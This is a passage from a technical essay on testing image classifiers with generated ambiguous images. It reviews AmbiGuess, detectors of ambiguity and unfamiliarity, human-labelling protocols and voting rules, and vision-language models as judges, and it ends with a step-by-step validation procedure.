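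A better control would add clear images from the same autoencoders to the training set, decoded from points inside the clusters, and leave out the ambiguous ones. This would make the generator's style familiar without exposing the networks to the mixtures. If top-2 accuracy on ambiguous digits rose from 0.64 to 0.90, most of the original shortfall would be due to style. If it stayed at 0.64, the networks' difficulty would be with the mixtures.

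### The earlier Ambiguous-MNIST

Training on ambiguous digits predates AmbiGuess. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues made Ambiguous-MNIST for this purpose in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) and combined it with ordinary MNIST as Dirty-MNIST. They trained networks on both kinds of digit, then tested them with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same setup.

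Ambiguous-MNIST is a weaker test of ambiguity than its name implies, because 37% of its images have labels that give all the probability to one digit. Weiss and colleagues also object that Mukhoti and colleagues selected the images using measures of a classifier's uncertainty, which would give an unfair advantage to a detector that relies on a similar measure.

Networks trained on Ambiguous-MNIST reached a top-1 accuracy of 72.5% on its test images, compared with 53.3% on the AmbiGuess digits after equivalent training. Weiss and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that the AmbiGuess digits are more ambiguous. However, some Ambiguous-MNIST images have clear labels, which could explain most of the gap. If the networks classified about 97% of those images correctly, as they did with ordinary digits, they were right about roughly 58% of the rest. The ambiguous images in Ambiguous-MNIST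 may therefore be nearly as ambiguous as the AmbiGuess digits.

### Detectors of ambiguity and of unfamiliarity

Weiss and colleagues also asked whether a program could tell which problem an image has. They tested 16 detectors, each of which scores how suspicious an image is. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random problem image than to a random ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

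Softmax entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its scores. The autoencoder detector measures how badly an autoencoder copies the image. LSA and MDSA use the outputs of one of the classifier's layers. LSA estimates how densely the outputs for training images of the predicted class cluster around the output for the image, and MDSA measures how far the image's output is from the centre of that class. All the classifiers had trained on both ambiguous and ordinary images.

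| Detector | Ambiguous digits | Clothing given to a digit classifier | Ambiguous clothing | Digits given to a clothing classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Entropy is best at finding ambiguous images because it responds to divided scores, whatever the picture looks like. It is worse at finding invalid images because a pair of trousers, for example, may look enough like a 1 for a digit classifier to give that class a high score. An autoencoder trained on digits copies trousers badly, but it copies a familiar mixture of 3 and 5 well. An autoencoder trained on clothing failed to detect digits as invalid, perhaps because a model that can copy detailed clothing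 can also copy a simple digit. A shirt is also easy to detect as invalid, and automatic validators built on autoencoders did much worse with malformed digits.

A detector that was blind to ambiguity would score about 0.5, but LSA scored 0.17, which means that it rated the ambiguous digits less surprising than ordinary ones 83% of the time. Blindness to ambiguity therefore doesn't fully explain LSA's result, although Weiss and colleagues read the low scores of LSA and MDSA as confirmation that these detectors respond only to unfamiliar images. AmbiGuess's pictures may vary less than real handwriting and so form a compact group inside the network. If so, the network could recognise them as a group, which strengthens the worry that it learned AmbiGuess's style.

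Entropy and the measures of unfamiliarity respond to different things, so a tester learns more by using both. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed measuring ambiguity by entropy and unfamiliarity by the density of training images in the network's internal features. When they trained on larger and larger parts of Dirty-MNIST, the density rose while the entropy stayed about the same, as one would expect if more data makes images more familiar but leaves them ambiguous.

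| | Features close to the training images | Features far from the training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low entropy | Probably a clear image | Unfamiliar, and the confidence means little |
| High entropy | Probably an ambiguous image | Unfamiliar, and possibly ambiguous or invalid too |

The right-hand column is a serious limitation, because most generated hybrids would probably belong there. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data could give the same unfamiliar image low, middling or high entropy. Entropy therefore can't show whether an unfamiliar image is also ambiguous. The detectors can flag images for which this is uncertain, but people have to judge whether those images are ambiguous.

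The left-hand column can also be wrong. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise ducks by their bills, without using ears. A rabbit with a duck's bill could then have the same internal features as an ordinary duck, with low entropy and high density, and both detectors would pass it as a clear duck.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a real example of this problem. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector, like MDSA, separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.54, because training had never required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

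### Whether the results hold for photographs

The closest tests on natural images use ambiguous or distorted photographs, and their results give mixed support for the pair of detectors. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, using blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs as the unfamiliar images and disagreement among human labellers as the measure of ambiguity.

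The method that best detected damaged photographs, which also uses Mahalanobis distance, gave scores that had no correlation with human disagreement. For nearly all the other methods, the rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.37 to 0.46. The Mahalanobis method's scores also correlated only weakly with those of an ordinary softmax classifier (a rank correlation of 0.15), so the two could complement each other.

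However, the distance method had an advantage because developers tune it on examples of unfamiliar images, and here those examples had the same kinds and degree of damage as the test images. Its lead disappeared when the damage was one step more severe. The method that Mukhoti and colleagues proposed was the worst at detecting damaged photographs, with an AUC of 0.675. For nine of the 13 tasks in the study, the ranking of methods on ImageNet differed substantially from the ranking on CIFAR-10. A detector's success on small grey digits is therefore weak evidence that it would work on photographs.

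Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether entropy and similar scores could tell ImageNet photographs with several correct labels from photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The AUC was only about 0.6. Combining these scores with a distance measure helped for some networks and some unfamiliar images, but not consistently. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it has several correct labels but may not be ambiguous in the way a duck-rabbit is, since everyone can see both objects. The result still matters, because a classifier that must choose one label may divide its probability among several labels for either kind of picture.

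Even when images are familiar, entropy may not match human uncertainty. The networks in Singh and Pakrashi's study classified ordinary photographs of familiar kinds, and the match was still weak. AmbiGuess's 0.97 came from networks trained on thousands of images from the same generator, so a tester shouldn't expect it from an ordinary classifier.

### Finding the same failure in real photographs

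Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used generated images to find failures in a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, then looked for the same failures in photographs. They first prompted Imagen, a text-to-image model, with "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" many times and collected the pictures that the classifier got wrong. They used Flamingo, a captioning model, to describe these pictures, then generated new images from the descriptions to see whether any detail made failures more common. Finally, they shortened each description that raised the failure rate to find which part was responsible.

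The classifier was much more likely to mistake a fly for a bee when the fly was on a flower, and to label a crayfish "chainlink fence" when it was in a net. To see whether this happened only with Imagen's pictures, the team made 30 pictures for each prompt with another generator, DALL·E 2. They also collected 30 pictures for each of four Google Image Search queries: "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net".

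| Source of images | Fly labelled "bee": plain / on a flower | Crayfish labelled "chainlink fence": plain / in a net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagen | 0.0014% / 0.72% | 0.00047% / 1.73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0 of 30 / 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 / 4 of 30 |
| Google Image Search | 0 of 30 / 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 / 4 of 30 |

Photographs of real flies rule out the possibility that the classifier's apparent mistakes come from a generator drawing the wrong insect. A generator asked for a fly on a flower might draw a bee, because its training pictures probably contain many bees on flowers. The answer "bee" would then be correct and the label wrong. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is more than enough to produce a 0.72% rate of apparent mistakes if the wrong objects happened to be bees. Testing on images from DALL·E 2 can't rule this out, because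 it could easily have the same habit as Imagen.

The counts from Google are very small, though. If flowers made no difference, the two flies mistaken for bees, out of 60 photographs, would both be on flowers about 25% of the time. For the four crayfish, the figure is about 6%. The photographs therefore give some support to the crayfish result and very little to the fly result. A few hundred photographs for each query would have been a much better test, and would have taken little work compared with generating the team's millions of images. Anyone repeating the test now would also have to check that the search results aren't AI-generated.

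A failure that also occurs with real photographs may be much rarer there than in generated images. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, while Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate of one in 10,000 for real crayfish. If a classifier had trouble with blue crayfish, that would be a real fault, but a test on Imagen's pictures would greatly exaggerate how often it matters.

Checking generated images against photographs works best for clear images of things that exist. Anyone can search for a photograph of a fly on a flower, and an expert can confirm that the insect is a fly. The check can also work for some blended and occluded images, since people write digits that could be a 4 or a 9 and animals stand behind fences. But failing to find such photographs in a small sample wouldn't show that the generated images were unfair, because ambiguous images are rare in ordinary collections.

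No real rabbit has a duck's bill, so there are no photographs of one to search for, but a tester could make a model and photograph it. This would remove the generator's texture and keep the strange combination of features. If the classifier still answered "teapot", the tester could rule out the generator's texture as the cause, but not the unfamiliarity of the combination.

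## How to judge ambiguity by showing images to people

Suppose a tester generates an image that mixes a duck and a rabbit, and of 20 people asked to label it, half choose duck and half choose rabbit. The image may be ambiguous, but the same result could come from people who saw a grey smudge and guessed, or who clicked without looking. The tester has to show that people recognise something in the image, that their answers divide between the intended classes, and that carelessness doesn't explain the division.

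The cheapest check is for researchers to look at some of the images themselves. Dunn and colleagues did this for altered portraits from a second GAN because they couldn't afford independent judges. Looking at a sample will reveal a generator that produces mostly noise. It is much less reliable for judging ambiguity, because researchers who know that an image mixes a duck and a rabbit can find both in a picture that strangers would call meaningless. Zhou and Firestone remark in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that some strange images "make sense" once a person knows which label a network gave them.

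A panel of strangers avoids this problem only if the question doesn't reveal the answer. For the ImageNet pictures, Dunn and colleagues told judges the intended class and, once a judge had accepted the original image, showed the altered one beside it. Judges could also open a web image search, which helps with unfamiliar classes such as redshank. But a judge who has just accepted one picture as a redshank will probably look for the same bird in the next. Having different people judge the original and altered images would avoid this.

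A timed experiment also controls how long people see each image and records how quickly they answer. It takes more work than an ordinary panel, but it can show whether people still disagree after a longer look.

### What different voting rules let through

Many studies reduce the judges' answers to a single verdict, and the rule they use can hide the disagreement that a tester is looking for. If a share $p$ of people would assign an image to the intended class, and judges answer independently, the chance that at least three of five judges choose that class is

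$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The chance that all five choose it is $p^5$. The table gives illustrative results for several rules. The last column assumes everyone else would choose the same other class.

| People who would choose the intended class | Majority of five choose it | All three of three choose it | All five choose it | Two judges give the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
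| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 34% | 17% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% | 59% | 82% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% | 95% | 98% |

A majority vote is a reasonable way to choose the best single label, but a poor way to find out whether an image is clear. An evenly split image passes half the time, and an image that splits people 70/30 usually passes. Requiring five judges to agree unanimously removes nearly all the evenly split images, but also discards 41% of the images that nine people in ten read the same way. That loss is acceptable in a contest that must be sure of every label, but it leaves too few slightly doubtful images for a tester who wants to know how a classifier handles them.

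Two judges are too few for either purpose, because they agree on half of the images that divide people evenly. This limits what the two-judge panels used by Maryam and colleagues and by Riccio and Tonella can show about any one image.

Discarding the images that judges disagree on can also make a generator look better than it is. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that creates test images by altering existing ones. People checked whether the pedestrians in driving scenes were still there after the changes. Of the 15 questions about pedestrians, 2 were dropped for lack of consensus, and these may have been the ambiguous ones. The reported validity of 84.6% corresponds to 11 of the remaining 13 questions, but 11 is only 73% of the original 15.

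Keeping the vote counts and using more judges is a better way to find ambiguous images. Suppose a tester shows each image to 20 people and calls it ambiguous if two classes get at least six votes each. About 96% of images that split people evenly between two classes would pass, compared with 58% of images that split them 70/30 and 1% of images that split them 90/10.

Even a 1% error rate matters when ambiguous images are rare. If people split evenly on 100 of 10,000 images and 90/10 on the rest, about 96 of the evenly split images would pass, along with about 112 of the others. More than half of the selected images would be fairly clear. Showing the selected images to 20 new people and applying the same rule would leave about 92 of the evenly split images and one or two of the others.

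### How forced choice can create a reading

Asking more people doesn't help if they have to name something they don't see. When the only choices are "duck" and "rabbit", guesses about a smudge will split roughly evenly, just as answers about a perfect duck-rabbit would. With ten digits to choose from, only about 20% of random guesses would be one of the two intended digits, so the duck and rabbit experiment is more exposed to this problem than variMNIST. But a longer list doesn't remove the problem, because people don't guess at random and may choose whichever label best fits a colour or a curve.

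A dispute about adversarial images shows how large this effect can be. Zhou and Firestone collected images that networks had misclassified. Many were "fooling" images, patterns that seem meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. In most of the experiments, people guessed which label the machine had chosen. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. In a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated how often people matched it on average. The table shows both measures.

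| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Answer "What is this?" from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight images like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
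| Altered digit, with the original digit ruled out | 89% | 16% | 11% |

The two measures differ so much because it is easy to beat chance. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded people would have met this standard. Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, none matched the machine on half or more of the images.

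Agreement also varied widely from image to image. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and many people chose that label. Agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 images.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the choice of labels mattered. They showed 200 people ten of the fooling images, with four labels for each. Half of the people saw three wrong labels drawn at random from the original list, while the other half saw wrong labels that the researchers had picked because they shared some visible feature with the image. In the second group, an image with a bright orange curve, which the network called a volcano, came with the choices "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". On average, people agreed with the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they shared a feature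 with the image. Guessing would have given 25%.

The images were the same in both groups, so the difference in results came from the choice of wrong labels. People evidently used the orange curve to rule out labels that didn't fit, without recognising a volcano. The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% isn't a neutral measure of what people see either.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of the images. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and that a classifier has no way to express this difference. Their results are good evidence that people can find some of the resemblances a network responds to, but not that people would see the object without a list of labels. Even when asked "What is this?", people were told to pick a label and could not answer "nothing".

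People shown the altered digits could usually still see the original digit, but the experiment didn't let them choose it. Their answers matched the machine's slightly more often than chance. A tester who asks what else a clear 4 could be will get other answers, but these shouldn't count as evidence that the 4 is ambiguous.

### Images that leave everyone unsure and images that divide confident people

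If ten people vote "duck" and ten vote "rabbit", all 20 may find the picture doubtful, or each may be sure of their answer. An ideal classifier would give 0.5 to each class in both cases, but the tester should respond to them differently. If everyone is unsure, a sharper picture may help. If confident people disagree, they may be using different definitions, and a clearer instruction may resolve the disagreement.

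Confidence ratings can separate these cases. If person $i$ gives "duck" a probability of $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $n$ people, then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The first term on the right measures how unsure each person is, and the second measures how much people disagree. If everyone answers 50%, the terms are 0.25 and 0. If half answer 100% and half answer 0%, the terms are 0 and 0.25.

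In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of this kind for SQUID-E, a dataset of 12,000 frames from online videos of 20 kinds of event, such as weddings and protests. The frames are real, so the correct event is known from the video even when a single frame doesn't reveal it. Six people rated each of 1,800 frames, using a slider from 0% to 100% to show how likely they thought it was that the frame came from a particular kind of event.

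The instructions told people to answer 0% only if something in the frame ruled the event out, 100% only if the frame could not belong to any other event, and 50% if both possibilities were equally likely. Without such guidance, two people who were equally confident might give different answers, such as 70% and 90%.

Sanders and colleagues selected careful judges by running a pilot and looking for answers that broke the instructions. They couldn't use agreement between judges, because honest people can disagree about ambiguous images. For example, they distrusted anyone who gave a low rating to a frame with text naming the event, or a rating above 5% to a completely black frame. The first rule is sensible, but the second is debatable, because the right rating for a frame with no evidence depends on how common the event is. A limit of 5% makes sense if the 20 events are equally likely, but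 a careful person who wasn't thinking of all 20 might well answer 50%.

The rank correlation between different people's ratings was 0.67. Five months later, five of the judges each rated 60 of their frames again, and their new ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with their old ones. People disagreed with each other only a little more than with their own earlier ratings. Dividing 0.67 by 0.79, a standard correction for inconsistency, gives a correlation of about 0.85 between people's underlying opinions. This estimate is rough because only five people rated frames twice, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement was inconsistency within each person.

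Sanders and colleagues trained a network on ordinary pictures of four kinds of event and tested it on SQUID-E. The network was more accurate on frames that people rated higher. It correctly classified about 34% of the frames with an average human rating below 20%, and about 75% of those with a rating above 80%. The researchers acknowledge that six ratings are too few to show the full distribution for any one frame.

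A slider for one event can't show that a frame is ambiguous between two particular events. A rating of 50% for "wedding" might mean "wedding or birthday party" or "I have no idea". For a duck-rabbit, people would need to divide 100 points among "duck", "rabbit", "something else" and "nothing recognisable".

Showing people the same image twice is another way to measure doubt, and it doesn't require them to rate their confidence. Suppose 20 people see an image twice, and their answers split about evenly between duck and rabbit each time. If everyone is unsure and guesses both times, about ten will change their answer, whereas nobody will if ten always see a duck and ten always see a rabbit. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the second showing should come after many other images or on another day.

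### What to tell judges about partial and unusual objects

People may also disagree because nobody told them whether something like a plastic duck counts as a bird. The instructions for the bird-or-bicycle contest show how much detail even a simple task requires.

Brown and colleagues describe the choice as bird, bicycle or ambiguous, but their full instructions ask separate questions about birds and bicycles. Each question has four answers: definitely yes, probably yes, probably no and definitely no. To answer "definitely", judges must also be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. A judge who is personally sure can therefore answer "probably" to warn the organisers that other people might see the image differently.

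For generated mixtures, asking people a separate yes-or-no question about each class is much better than a forced choice. A forced choice between "bird" and "bicycle" could give a 50/50 split both for a bird riding a bicycle and for random noise, whereas separate questions get two yeses for the first image and two noes for the second.

Toys, paintings and cartoons counted as birds or bicycles at this stage. A photograph of a bicycle with a toy bird on the saddle would therefore fail, because it contains both. Judges then marked the largest bird or bicycle in the picture and answered three more questions about it:

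- Is all of it inside the picture?
- Is all of it visible, with nothing in front of it?
- Is it a real bird or bicycle, not a toy, drawing or sculpture?

An image qualified only if every judge was certain and the object passed all three checks and filled at least half of the picture. Photorealistic renderings were allowed, so a generated image could qualify.

These exclusions suit a contest about obvious images. A tester interested in occluded objects should ask the same questions but keep the excluded images and record which objects are partly hidden.

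The organisers also planned to publish every judge's answers and to let contestants appeal. Publishing individual answers is a good idea for any test of this kind, because other researchers can then apply a different voting rule without recruiting new judges.

### Viewing time, attention checks and expertise

Brief displays measure people's first impressions and are useful for comparing people with networks. Zhou and Firestone mention earlier work in which people saw altered photographs for 63 milliseconds and sometimes mistook a dog for a cat. Dujmović and colleagues note that the effect was small, with accuracy falling by less than 10%. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also report that subtle changes made to fool networks can influence people, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

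The right viewing time depends on the task. Half a second may be reasonable for something a driver has to recognise, while a radiologist can study a scan for minutes. If no time is an obvious choice, a tester can show the images briefly to one group and without a time limit to another. If only the first group disagrees about an image, it is hard to recognise quickly but not ambiguous to people who have enough time.

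The order of the images also matters. In the experiment with television static, people did better on later trials, perhaps because they had learned what to look for or had ruled out images they had already matched. Showing each person the images in a different random order prevents practice from favouring particular images.

Attention checks should use images with obvious answers. Maryam and colleagues included one such check in each survey and accepted only workers with an approval rating above 95%. A single check is weak when there are few choices, since someone clicking at random between "duck" and "rabbit" has a 50% chance of passing. With ten checks and one mistake allowed, that chance drops to about 1%.

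Very fast answers are another warning sign. Zhou and Firestone excluded people whose median response took less than a second and found the same overall results with and without them. Reporting both results is good practice because a tester who chooses the cut-off after seeing the data could remove inconvenient answers.

For medical images, the judges should be people who would normally make the decision, and the tester should report their level of training. Expertise can also matter for everyday pictures. Sanders and colleagues suggest, for example, that people familiar with Japanese weddings would probably recognise a frame from a Japanese princess's wedding more easily. All of their judges were in the United States.

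### Using models as judges

Vision-language models could answer the same questions far more cheaply than people, but recent tests suggest that their answers don't always depend on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced the X-rays with other images to see whether the answers changed. One model answered "yes" whatever the image was. Four others did use the image, but when the new X-ray had the opposite label, they still repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right, which were now wrong.

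*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that judged whether phrases in 200 sentences were literal or figurative. The models also saw an image, which the instructions made irrelevant. The images changed some of the answers, even for the seven models that had passed a test of whether they could replace human annotators. When an answer differed between a matching and a misleading image, it moved towards the meaning shown only 37% of the time. Since the models were judging sentences, this is weak evidence about how they judge pictures. But it shows that a model can pass a test for replacing human annotators and still be affected by details that shouldn't matter.

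Neither study used ambiguous generated images, and the first tested only open-weight models, so a stronger model might do well. A tester could find out by comparing the model's answers with people's, image by image, on a few hundred clear, ambiguous and invalid images. Average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a model could match the majority label every time and still fail to identify the images people disagree about. Asking one model 20 times isn't a substitute for asking 20 people, because the model's answers may vary due to random sampling or not vary at all.

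A safer way to save effort is to use people and programs together. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines human checks with 13 measures that compare images. It found that comparisons of pixels and of more abstract features both helped predict which test images were valid. This could reduce how many invalid images people have to look at, but it doesn't show which valid images are ambiguous.

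### A procedure for testing generated images

The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Write down what each class includes, with rules for toys, drawings, and hidden or incomplete objects. Decide who counts as an informed judge.
2. Choose generated images at random, not by how convincing they look. Add clear images of each class from the same generator, and some that are deliberately meaningless.
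3. Show the images to a few people without any labels and ask what they see. If nobody mentions either intended class, the image probably isn't a mixture of the two.
4. Show each image to at least 20 other people who don't know which classes it mixes. Ask about each class separately, and allow "something else" and "nothing recognisable". Ask how confident they are.
5. Use a different random order for each person, and repeat about a tenth of the images much later in the session. If viewing time might matter, test a second group with a different limit.
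6. Exclude people only for mistakes on the obvious images or for implausibly fast answers, using limits set in advance. Never exclude someone for disagreeing about an image under test.
7. Call an image invalid if most people recognise nothing or see something outside the listed classes. Call it ambiguous if at least six of 20 people favour each of two classes, and clear if at least 19 agree. Leave the others undecided.
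8. Show the ambiguous images to 20 new people before using them to test a classifier, and use the new answers as the response distribution. Publish all the individual answers, including those for the images that were rejected.

For 500 images, step 4 would require 10,000 responses. At ten seconds each, that is about 28 hours in total, or less than an hour and a half for each of 20 judges.
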